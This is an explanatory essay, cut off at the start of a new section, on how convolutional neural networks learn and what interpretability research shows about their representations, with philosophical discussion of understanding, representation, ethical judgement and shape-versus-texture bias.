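# Whether Convolutional Neural Networks Can Understand, and Whether Learned Representations Can Ground Ethical Judgement

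## How convolutional networks learn, and the two questions about them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an artificial neural network that engineers use mostly on images. It slides small filters over a picture, stacks the results in layers, and ends with a score for each category, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine", on a fixed list. An algorithm sets the filters during training by adjusting millions of numbers until the network's outputs match the labels that people have attached to example pictures. The success of these networks has raised two questions, whose answers depend in part on how the networks work. Does such a network understand anything about what is in the picture, or does it only process patterns? And could representations that a machine learns from data ever support a judgement about right and wrong?

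### From pixels to a class score

A greyscale digital image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. For example, a patch four pixels high and six wide in which every row reads 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 1 shows a bright vertical strip on a dark background. A filter is also a grid of numbers, called its weights, and could be three by three with every row reading 1, 0, −1.

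To apply the filter, the program lays it over the top left corner of the patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. Each row contributes 1 − 8 = −7, so the total is −21. The program then moves the filter one pixel to the right and does the same again, until it has covered every position. There are four positions across and two down, and since all the rows of the patch are alike, both rows of results read −21, −21, 0, 21. This operation is convolution, and the grid of results is a feature map. In symbols, with weights $w$, pixels $x$ and a constant $b$ (the bias, here zero), the result at row $r$ and column $c$ is

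$$z_{r,c} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} w_{ij}\,x_{r+i-1,\;c+j-1}$$

The result is large and positive where brightness drops from left to right, as it does at the right border of the strip. It is zero where brightness is even, and negative at the left border, where brightness rises.

Next, the rectifier replaces every negative number with zero. Max-pooling then divides the map into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. The table shows one row at each stage, for the original patch and for a copy with the strip one pixel further left.

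| | Original patch | Strip one pixel to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 1 | 1, 8, 8, 8, 1, 1 |
| After the filter | −21, −21, 0, 21 | −21, 0, 21, 21 |
| After the rectifier | 0, 0, 0, 21 | 0, 0, 21, 21 |
| After max-pooling | 0, 21 | 0, 21 |

The pooled results are the same even though the pixels differ. This tolerance is small, since moving the strip one more pixel changes the pooled row to 21, 21. Buckner's *Deep Learning*, a survey for philosophers written in 2018, treats this discarding of detail as a kind of abstraction. The rectifier also discards the strip's left-hand border, but a second filter with the signs reversed would detect it, and a real layer has many filters, each with its own feature map.

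A three-by-three filter applies the same nine weights at every position, which engineers call weight sharing. It needs only those nine weights and a bias for the whole picture, whereas a unit that took input from every pixel of a grey picture 100 pixels square would need 10,000 weights, and its neighbour another 10,000. As Hadji and Wildes explain in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), the design exploits the fact that neighbouring pixels are usually highly correlated, so local connections can capture much of the structure in a picture. The design also assumes that a feature worth detecting in one part of a picture is worth detecting everywhere. This makes less sense for portraits in which every face is centred, because the eyes always appear in the same place, and designers sometimes drop weight sharing for such pictures.

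The next layer runs new filters over the pooled maps. In the example, each pooled number depends on a four-by-four block of pixels, so the output of a three-by-three filter in the second layer depends on an eight-by-eight block, and this area keeps growing with each layer. Because each filter takes input from all the maps below it, it can respond to combinations of features, such as a vertical border that meets a horizontal one. Buckner says CNNs have from 5 to 250 layers or more, compared with three or four in typical networks of the 1980s and early 1990s. Depth mainly makes a network more efficient, because later layers can reuse what earlier ones have computed.

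At the top, each output unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, and there is one such unit per category. The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) has five convolutional layers, 60 million adjustable numbers and 1,000 outputs. A function by the name of softmax turns the scores $s$ into positive numbers that add up to one,

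$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### Training on labelled images

The edge filter above is hand-made. Engineers used to design the operations that turned an image into a convenient description, and only the classifier on top learned from data. A CNN learns both the operations and the classifier. Its weights start as random numbers, so its first answers are no better than guesses, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the answers.

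Suppose the network gives the three scores above for a picture whose label is "dog". The loss, a number for how bad the answer is, is the negative logarithm of the probability that went to the correct label: −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. (A probability of 0.99 would have cost only 0.01.) Calculus then gives, for every weight in the network, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. For the scores themselves the rule is simple. The slope of the loss is the probability minus one for the correct category, and just the probability for every other category. Here that makes +0.67 for cat, −0.76 for dog and +0.09 for truck, so the dog score has to go up and the other two down. An algorithm known as backpropagation carries these slopes down through the layers by the chain rule until it reaches the first filters, and gradient descent moves each weight a little against its slope,

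$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over batches of pictures, a great many times.

The labels come from people. ImageNet, long the standard collection for this purpose, held 14,197,122 pictures in August 2014 under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of ImageNet's yearly contest took photographs from Flickr and search engines and crowdsourced the annotations. The contest used 1,000 of the headings and gave each picture in its classification task exactly one label, even if the picture showed several objects, such as a dog, a sofa and a lamp.

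A low loss on the training pictures does not show that a network can classify new ones, because it may have memorised the training labels. Buckner cites a 2016 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that deep networks can memorise the labels of very large training sets, even when the labels are random. Researchers therefore test networks on pictures not used in training. They also make memorising harder, for example by shifting or rotating the training pictures, or by switching off some units from time to time.

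In a trained network, each layer responds to an input with a pattern of internal activity, called a learned representation, which the network uses to compute its output. For the patch above, the representation is the pair 0, 21. In a large network, it is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a layer can pass on a difference between two pictures only if their lists differ.

The sceptic claims that CNNs only process patterns, meaning that they map inputs to outputs using regularities in the training examples, with no further grasp of what the examples are about. Both sides agree that CNNs exploit regularities, since the training procedure rewards nothing else. The word "dog" enters the calculation only as the number of an output unit, so replacing all the category names with arbitrary codes would not change the weights that the same training run produces. The two sides disagree about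 whether CNNs have any further grasp. The sceptic cannot rule it out from the training procedure alone, because a procedure that rewards only correct labels might still produce something richer as a means to them. In 2018 Hadji and Wildes still counted "exactly what has been learned?" among the main open questions about these networks.

### From the cat's visual cortex to image-text models

The design came from biology. In the 1950s and 1960s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found simple cells, which respond most to an edge of a particular orientation within a small region, and complex cells, whose response depends less on where the edge falls. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled his neocognitron on this arrangement around 1980. Its layers alternate between units that detect a local feature and units that tolerate small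 shifts in it, much as convolution and pooling do, but it learned without labels. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks with backpropagation from the late 1980s, and by 1996 some American banks were using one to read cheques. Wider use came only with large labelled collections and fast graphics processors. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet, the network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues, failed to include the correct label in its five best guesses for about 16 per cent of the test pictures, compared with about 26 per cent for the next best entry. From 2013 most entries were deep CNNs, and by 2017 the lowest error was below 3 per cent.

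Vision transformers now compete with CNNs. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and learns which patches to relate to each other, however far apart they are. Its design assumes much less about the two-dimensional layout of images than a CNN's does, so it must learn most spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, who introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), found that this lowers accuracy when training data are limited. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, their models scored a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size. After first training on 303 million pictures, the largest model reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, about level with the best CNN of the time.

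Models trained on images with text learn from captions instead of a fixed set of categories. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training pulls the lists of true pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. A user can then sort pictures into new categories without labelled examples, by writing each category's name as a caption and choosing the one whose list is closest to the picture's. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million pairs from the internet, and it matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard CNN, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. The new training signal doesn't require a new architecture, since five of the eight image networks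 they trained this way were CNNs.

Many of the general-purpose image models that researchers now build on are vision transformers, including the versions of CLIP and DINOv2 used for comparison in *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026). CNNs have also improved. *MAPS* (2026) lists ImageNet accuracies, counting only each model's first guess, from 56.5 per cent for AlexNet to 84.1 per cent for the more recent ConvNeXt-Base. CNNs are still common in medical imaging. Four of the six networks that *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026) compares for grading diabetic eye disease are convolutional.

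They may also remain the better choice where data are scarce. In *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained 64 image networks from scratch to mark out the trees in computer-rendered forest scenes and estimate their distance. Convolutional networks and convolutional-transformer hybrids dominated the top of the ranking, and three of the four plain vision transformers failed outright. However, the test pictures show only five scenes, and Lin and colleagues note that pretrained networks might rank differently.

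### Understanding and ethical judgement

The question about understanding is whether what a CNN or one of its successors learns amounts to understanding or only to pattern processing. High scores do not answer it. In the forest comparison, trees filled 75 to 91 per cent of every frame, and 25 of the 64 networks labelled almost everything "tree". They still scored about 0.93 out of 1 on the usual measure of overlap with the true tree area. The failure showed up only in measures of the background and of the trees' outlines. A subtler example comes from *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), which tested image networks as components of models that handle pictures and language together. Among the plain vision transformers, those with higher ImageNet accuracy produced worse combined models. Understanding evidently takes more than naming objects correctly, but what else it takes is disputed.

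The ethical question is whether representations learned from data could ever support ethical judgement. The relevant outputs are moral verdicts, which are labels such as "wrong" or "acceptable" that a person or a system attaches to a case. An engineer can train a network to output these labels by replacing the 1,000 object names with two verdicts, collecting pictures or written cases along with people's verdicts on them, and running the same gradient descent with the same loss formula.

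The question about ethical judgement seems to be separate from the question about understanding, rather than a harder version of it. Suppose that some future network understands scenes as well as any person does. From a photograph of one man kneeling on another man's arm, it can work out who is in pain, who is causing it, and what would probably happen if a bystander stepped in. All of this is knowledge of how things are, and a torturer could use it as well as a nurse could. A system could apparently have all of it while nothing in the system counted as a reason for or against doing anything. Perhaps anyone who really understood the pain would thereby see that it is bad, but that is a substantive claim about morality, and no result in image recognition establishes it.

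A network might agree with people's moral verdicts nearly all the time without understanding why any act is wrong. If most of the training pictures labelled "wrong" contain a blade or a gun, and few of the others do, the network can predict the label by detecting weapons, and it will score well on test pictures from the same source. A photograph of a surgeon about to make an incision could reveal that the network is only detecting weapons, but only if someone thought to include one in the test.

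The two questions are related. If judging an act morally requires understanding what someone did and to whom, then a system without understanding cannot make moral judgements. The claim that judgement requires understanding needs its own argument. Even if it is true, a person making the judgement could still use the system's representations, much as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient uses a thermometer.

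## What the layers of a trained network represent

Engineers call any pattern of activity in a layer a representation, whether or not it stands for anything. The filter's output in the worked example was easy to interpret because a person had picked the nine weights. A trained network learns its weights from data, so researchers have to find out by experiment what its parts respond to. They have become fairly good at this, at least for the early layers of image networks. Philosophers disagree about whether a part that responds to dogs also represents dogs.

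### Working back from activity to pictures

Suppose all that is left of a photograph is the list of numbers it produced in some layer. How much of the photograph could anyone recover? Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tackled this with a method they call inversion, in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the layer's response to a picture $x$, and $x_0$ for the original photograph. A program starts from another picture, such as random noise, and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent to make this quantity small:

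$$C\,\frac{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0)\rVert^2} + R(x)$$

The fraction measures how far the two responses differ. The penalty $R$ is high for pictures that look unnatural, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ wildly, and the constant $C$ balances the fraction against the penalty. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. If the layer has discarded a detail, the reconstruction can get that detail wrong without increasing the fraction. The two strips in the earlier example both give 0 and 21 after pooling, so inversion from these numbers could return either strip.

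Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from the activations of individual layers in AlexNet and two other CNNs. Several layers kept photographically accurate information about the original image, and tolerance to changes in the image increased from layer to layer. But the reconstructions only show what information a layer keeps, which may include details that no later layer uses, such as the exact pattern of a carpet.

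Feature visualisation applies the same method to a single unit, meaning one filter together with its output. The program again starts from noise, but now it changes the pixels to raise the unit's output as far as possible. Researchers also collect the photographs that activate the unit most. Those photographs contain a lot besides whatever the unit responds to, whereas the program adds things to its picture only because they raise the output.

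A picture optimised only to make a unit respond very strongly becomes a mess of fine, meaningless patterns. *Feature Visualization* (2017) links these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them while people see no relevant change. Researchers get readable pictures by penalising fine detail, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the picture at random between optimisation steps. A critique with the same title, Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, objects that much of this adjustment serves to make the pictures intelligible to people. The objection has some force, because if a unit responds more strongly to static than to a drawing of an eye, a method that rules out static cannot show that the unit is an eye detector. The best defence is that photographs rarely contain such static, so the readable pictures are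 a better guide to how the unit behaves in ordinary use.

Even a picture that is easy to interpret can mislead. A picture generated for one unit in GoogLeNet, a CNN also called InceptionV1, had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers made the program generate several pictures that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and the pictures had mainly the texture of fur in common. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

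### From labelled units to circuits

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts numbers on such labels. Boge (2024), a philosopher of science, describes it in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. The method needs a collection of pictures in which people have labelled every pixel with, for example, its colour and the object it belongs to. For each unit, the researchers set a threshold so high that the unit exceeds it only about half a per cent of the time, and they mark the regions of each picture where it does. They then compare those regions with the regions that people labelled "dog", say, using the intersection over union:

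$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in at least one of them}}$$

If the unit marks 300 pixels, people labelled 500 as dog, and 200 are in both, the score is 200/600, or about 0.33. The method adds up the areas over the whole collection before dividing. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted. Agreement was highest for the later convolutional layers, where units tend to match objects rather than colours or edges.

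A high score shows only that a unit's activity and a human label tend to occur in the same places. To go further, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying circuits, which are small groups of features and the weights that connect them. A feature here corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, which is a weighted combination of units and often just a single unit. Curves made a good test case because researchers widely accept that CNNs have edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge.

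Ten units in one early layer of InceptionV1 respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Cammarata and colleagues report the most thorough tests in *Curve Detectors*, for a unit labelled 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activate it most are of clocks. The researchers traced the activity back to the layer below and found that the unit was responding to the curved edge rather than to the clock itself. Without seeing how strongly the unit had responded, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The strength of the unit's response differed clearly between the four groups. Simple drawings of curves could raise its activation up to 24 standard deviations above average, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference.

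The same tests also revealed weaknesses. Strong responses are so rare that most images a person would call curves seem to produce a weak response or none, although some of this may be labelling error. When the researchers weighted each level of response by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's expected output. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the response by several standard deviations.

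The weights provide a different kind of evidence. Each curve unit takes much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before, and the large positive weights lie along the path of the curve. In effect, the unit adds up the evidence for a curve at each point along its length. To check this account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). Its responses to drawn curves approximated those of the trained units across a range of sizes and orientations. They probably could not have achieved this if they had badly misunderstood how the trained units work.

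In later layers, Olah and colleagues describe a unit that detects dog heads in any pose. They say the network visibly combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog head, and wheels and windows into a car. There is less evidence for these units than for curve detectors, because some of the tests need many artificial images, and dog heads are much harder to model than curves are to draw.

### More features than units

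Many units do not fit any single label. One in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the images optimised to activate the unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately.

Their explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has units, by spreading each feature over several of them. A small example shows how this is possible. Take two units whose outputs can be negative, and three features, each stored as an arrow of length one in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

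$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To detect a feature, a later unit multiplies the two outputs by the coordinates of that feature's arrow, adds the products and applies the rectifier. If only the first feature is present, the three sums are 1, −½ and −½, and the rectifier turns them into 1, 0 and 0, correctly showing the first feature alone. If only the first two are present, the sums are ½, ½ and −1, so both register at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and none registers. Superposition therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, such as cat faces and car fronts, but neither of the two units has a meaning by itself.

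A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes a layer's activity $a$ and computes a longer list of numbers $f$, from which it must reconstruct the activity as $\hat a$. Training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

where the second term makes it costly to have many non-zero entries in $f$. In the example above, the ideal result would be a list of three numbers, one for each arrow. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this to the early layers of the same network. There had been gaps in the family of curve units, orientations for which no unit seemed responsible, and the autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled them. They also split some polysemantic units into purer parts.

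Newer work studies models trained on images with text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on CLIP and found features that came much closer to having one meaning each than CLIP's own units did. By changing a feature inside CLIP's image network, they could also steer what a connected language model wrote about a picture. Such a list of features may not be a reliable inventory of what the network contains, because the researcher chooses its length and the value of $\lambda$, and different choices produce different features.

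In 2021 OpenAI reported that one unit in a convolutional version of CLIP responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers compared it to a cell that neuroscientists had found in the human brain, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Another unit in CLIP responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and the researchers exploited it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. CLIP could also often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. The information must be somewhere in the network's activity, perhaps as a direction or in some more complicated form.

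### When a dog unit represents dogs

A state carries information about dogs if learning the state changes how likely it is that there is a dog. Suppose that 10 per cent of the pictures in a collection show dogs, but 80 per cent of those that activate a certain unit do. Then the unit carries information about dogs. The pixels carry at least as much, because the network computes the unit's output from them and cannot add information about the scene. If carrying information were enough for representing, the pixels would already represent everything about the scene that the later layers do. The later layers put the information in a form that is easy to use, so a natural first condition for representing is that something uses the information.

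If a researcher can train a separate classifier to tell from a layer's activity whether a picture contains a dog, the layer carries that information. But the network may not use it. Suppose a unit's activity closely matched the presence of dogs, but every weight leading from it to later layers were zero. The unit would have no effect on anything the network does, so it would represent dogs at most for the researcher.

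Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by changing the unit's activation and observing the effect on the output. In a 2018 study that Boge discusses, Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures and found units that matched trees. As they set more of these units to zero, fewer trees remained in the pictures. In InceptionV1, removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks makes the network misclassify animals that face right. To test the dog unit, one would set it to zero and see whether the network still recognises dogs. The effect should be specific to dogs, whereas deleting the cat-and-car unit could harm recognition of both cats and cars. Finding no effect would not prove that the network does not use the unit, because other units may do the same job.

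Even if a unit passes both tests, it may be unclear what it represents. Suppose the dog unit also responds to a wolf. The response is a mistake if the unit represents dogs but correct if it represents dogs-or-wolves, and the unit's activity carries information about dogs-or-wolves just as it does about dogs. Every apparent mistake can be explained away like this. If the unit also responds to a spoon the colour of fur, we can say that it represents dogs-or-wolves-or-certain-spoons, and so it is never wrong. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. A state that can never be wrong does not rule out any way the world could be, so an account of representation has to allow for misrepresentation.

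The usual remedy is to attribute a function to the state. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even when it fails, because hearts that pumped blood helped our ancestors survive. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers have explained mental representation in terms of such functions, and training is a rough counterpart to natural selection. What the unit represents when it responds to the wolf would then depend on how training produced its weights.

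Perhaps the training pictures included wolves labelled "wolf", and the unit raises only the scores for dog breeds. Its responses to wolves then increased the loss, and gradient descent adjusted the weights to weaken those responses. In that case, the unit's function is to detect dogs, and its response to the wolf is an error that training failed to remove. But perhaps the unit raises the scores for huskies and timber wolves, which are both among the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet contest. Then its response to wolves helped to lower the loss, and the unit is a working detector of dog-like animals that was wrongly called a dog unit.

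The unit's function is hard to settle if the training pictures included no wolves. "Detect dogs" and "detect dogs or wolves" then fit its history equally well, since training for either would have produced the same weights. One response is that the people who wrote the labels meant dogs, but then the unit gets its function from them, as a smoke alarm gets its function from its manufacturer. Another is that the content is vague, and the unit represents something like a dog-like appearance. The second response is probably better for many units, and it still allows a unit to be wrong when it responds to a spoon, provided that the training pictures included spoons.

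### Proxies, idealised models and habits

Boge doubts that networks have meaningful contents at all, but he takes the experiments on tree units seriously. He proposes that networks develop functional concept proxies. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept throughout a certain set of tasks, but fails to do so in some task outside that set. The dog unit fits this definition well. In a test without wolves, it may do whatever the concept of a dog does for a person sorting pictures, but it fails to do so when wolves are included. The definition is deliberately permissive. On Boge's view, an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", but engineers put it there, while deep networks can develop proxies for themselves.

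In the picture-generating network, Bau and colleagues also found units that caused flaws, such as greyish-violet smudges, and they improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge uses this finding as part of his case that the network has learned nothing more than proxies. He argues that if smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds are, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it, and it has probably just learned which pixels go together. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a painter with a shaky hand can also leave stray marks in a picture of a bedroom without taking them for furniture. The smudges would be better evidence if switching off the units that caused them had also removed the beds.

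In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) traces much of the confusion about what networks represent to different senses of the word "representation". In neuroscience and AI research, a representation is an internal pattern that affects behaviour or helps to achieve some goal. Duede calls this the functional sense, and thinks networks trivially have such representations. Philosophers of science use the word in a relational sense, in which a scale model represents a bridge by being similar to it or by corresponding to it part by part. A deep network also represents something in this sense, because its inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but only as a highly idealised model does. In a regression of house prices on floor area, the coefficient means the price of an extra square metre, but Duede sees no good reason to believe that the units and weights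 inside a deep network have meanings like that.

He argues first that heat maps are open to many readings. A map may suggest that a network recognises eagles by the beak even if the network really depends on the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs. Second, he says, the fact that each layer transforms the one before shows at most that it represents that earlier layer, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting. Finally, he argues that if every unit contributes to every content the network represents, and the smallest change to the training data alters all the weights, then what any one unit does is more or less an accident.

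The work on curves answers part of this, since it does not depend on heat maps alone. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, which would be strange if the roles of units were accidents. But a curve detector responds to a line in the picture, and Duede's conclusion is about the things the picture shows. Kieval makes a similar point in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. He argues that experiments on hidden units can show that a network uses certain information, but that this explains the network rather than the thing it models, and a scientist cannot necessarily reason from the units to the world. He adds that the network itself is the user of these internal representations. That matters little to a scientist who wants to learn about dogs, but by saying it Kieval comes close to conceding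 that the network represents dogs.

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) prefer not to describe a network's hidden activity as representing external things. They reject the idea that this activity consists of symbols. The builder of a simple computer decides what a 1 in a given cell stands for, but nobody has decided what a hidden unit stands for, and researchers cannot break a network's operation down into steps that use symbols. Engineers do reuse a layer's activity as a summary of a picture for another task, but it is then a representation for the engineer, and it corresponds to one picture rather than to a general property.

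They suggest thinking of habits instead, and borrow an example from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A blind man who is used to his cane perceives the kerb with the tip. He does not work out the cane's position from the pressure on his palm and then infer the shape of the kerb. His past experience has become a skill, much as the training pictures change a network's weights without the network having to store each one.

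This is a good case against symbols, but the conditions about use, intervention and function do not involve symbols, so a state could meet them without anyone having assigned it a meaning. The hand-built curve detectors also show that researchers can sometimes break a learned skill into parts, even if those parts are not symbols. Beckmann and colleagues follow phenomenologists in setting aside whether an external world exists to describe how things appear. That makes it hard to say what has gone wrong when a dog unit responds to a wolf, because the error lies in how the response relates to the animal.

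### Networks and human vision

People's visual systems surely represent dogs, so if a network's layers worked in the same way, we would have reason to think they represent dogs too. Brain-Score, which Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks networks by this similarity. Researchers show the same pictures to macaques and to a network. They fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activations to the responses of each recorded neuron, then test how well it predicts that neuron's responses to other pictures. The score combines these results with a measure of how closely the network's confusions between objects match people's. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally scored better, but the relation weakened above about 70 per cent accuracy.

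Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues objected, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), that good predictions of this kind do not reveal which features produce them. Suppose that in a set of pictures all the animals are furry and all the furniture is smooth. A network that detects only fur could then predict the activity of neurons that respond to animal shapes. To find out which feature the network uses, one would have to vary fur and shape separately, as psychologists do in experiments. Bowers and colleagues argue that deep networks account for almost none of the results of such experiments. Duede is just as sceptical, comparing the argument from the brain to the claim that aeroplanes can fly because birds have wings too. He also cites the philosopher Catherine Stinson on how CNNs differ from the brain. In the visual cortex, roughly ten times as much information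 flows backwards as forwards, whereas a standard CNN has no backward flow when it classifies a picture.

The journal published the article with many commentaries. Golan, Taylor and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, rather than one hypothesis that an experiment could refute. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues defended shared benchmarks for models that take images as input. Both replies reasonably defend the research programme, but they give less support to any particular network, because a network could score highly on a benchmark without representing dogs as people do.

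Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared the contents more directly, in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used about 4.7 million judgements in which people saw pictures of three objects, from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out. For VGG-16, a standard CNN, they took the activity in a late layer, found the two most similar pictures of each three and counted the remaining one as the network's choice. Then they looked for a small number of dimensions that would explain the choices. Each object gets a value on every dimension, and two objects are similar to the extent that they have high values on the same ones:

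$$s_{ij}=\sum_k v_{ik}\,v_{jk}$$

The softmax formula turns the three similarities into the probability of each choice. If the similarity were 2 between dog and wolf, 1 between dog and spoon, and 0 between wolf and spoon, the spoon would be the odd one out with a probability of 0.67.

The method yielded roughly 70 dimensions each for people and for the network. Mahner and colleagues found that the human dimensions mostly concerned what things are, while the network's mostly concerned visual properties. Given a dog, a wolf and a spoon, for instance, a person and a network may both leave out the spoon, but the person may do so because dogs and wolves are animals, and the network because both are furry. Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name from the pictures that scored highest on them, but comparing them directly with the human dimensions showed substantial differences.

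## Which cues recognition depends on

A cue is a kind of visual information on which a classification may depend, such as a dog's outline, fur or colour. The odd-one-out judgements suggested that a network relies on appearance more than people do, but they did not separate one visual cue from another. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether CNNs recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture. Much of the confusion comes from treating three different claims about a cue as the same claim. The first is that a layer encodes the cue, so that someone could read it from the layer's activity. The second is that the cue determines the network's classification when another cue indicates a different category. The third is that the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on the cue, so that removing it lowers accuracy.

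Even in a very simple network, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points if the texture in the picture fits it and 2 points if the shape does. Its layers also encode colour, but colour doesn't affect the points. A cat with an elephant's skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network answers "elephant". An ordinary cat gets 5 points for "cat", or 2 if the texture is blurred away and 3 if the shape is scrambled. No other category gets any points, so the network answers "cat" in all three cases. This network follows texture whenever the two cues conflict, but it still recognises ordinary objects when either cue is removed, and it encodes colour without using it.

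### A cat with an elephant's skin

The cat with an elephant's skin comes from an experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 assigned the cat image a probability of about 64 per cent of being an "Indian elephant", and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

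Ten people also sorted the images into 16 categories, after seeing each one for a fraction of a second. Geirhos and colleagues then counted the answers that matched the shape, $n_s$, and those that matched the texture, $n_t$, and calculated

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape, counting only answers that match either its shape or its texture. It was 95.9 per cent for people and 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50. AlexNet had the highest shape bias of the four networks in the main comparison, at 42.9 per cent.

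The networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. But line drawings are unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, so the unfamiliar style could also explain the failure. Style transfer reduces this problem because it produces images whose statistics are closer to those of photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Its five best guesses included the correct label for 82.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas those of a network trained on ordinary photographs included it for only 16.4 per cent of the repainted ones. The preference for texture is therefore not built into the architecture.

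In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the source of texture bias in how networks are trained. Engineers commonly cut a random piece out of each training picture, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarge it to full size. Such a piece may show plenty of a dog's fur but only part of its shape. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. With larger random crops, colour changes, blur, noise and longer training, it reached 62.2 per cent, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. Replacing convolution with a form of attention, the operation vision transformers use to relate patches of an image to each other, made hardly any difference.

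They also trained a simple classifier to identify either the shape or the texture of the blended images from activity in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, keeping AlexNet's weights fixed. The classifier identified shape correctly 77.9 per cent of the time and texture 65.6 per cent, where guessing would score about 6 per cent. Yet the same AlexNet had a shape bias of only 37.5 per cent. Shape information survived the convolutional layers but became harder to read in the layers after them, so a network that calls the cat an elephant may still encode the cat's outline.

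### Removing one cue at a time

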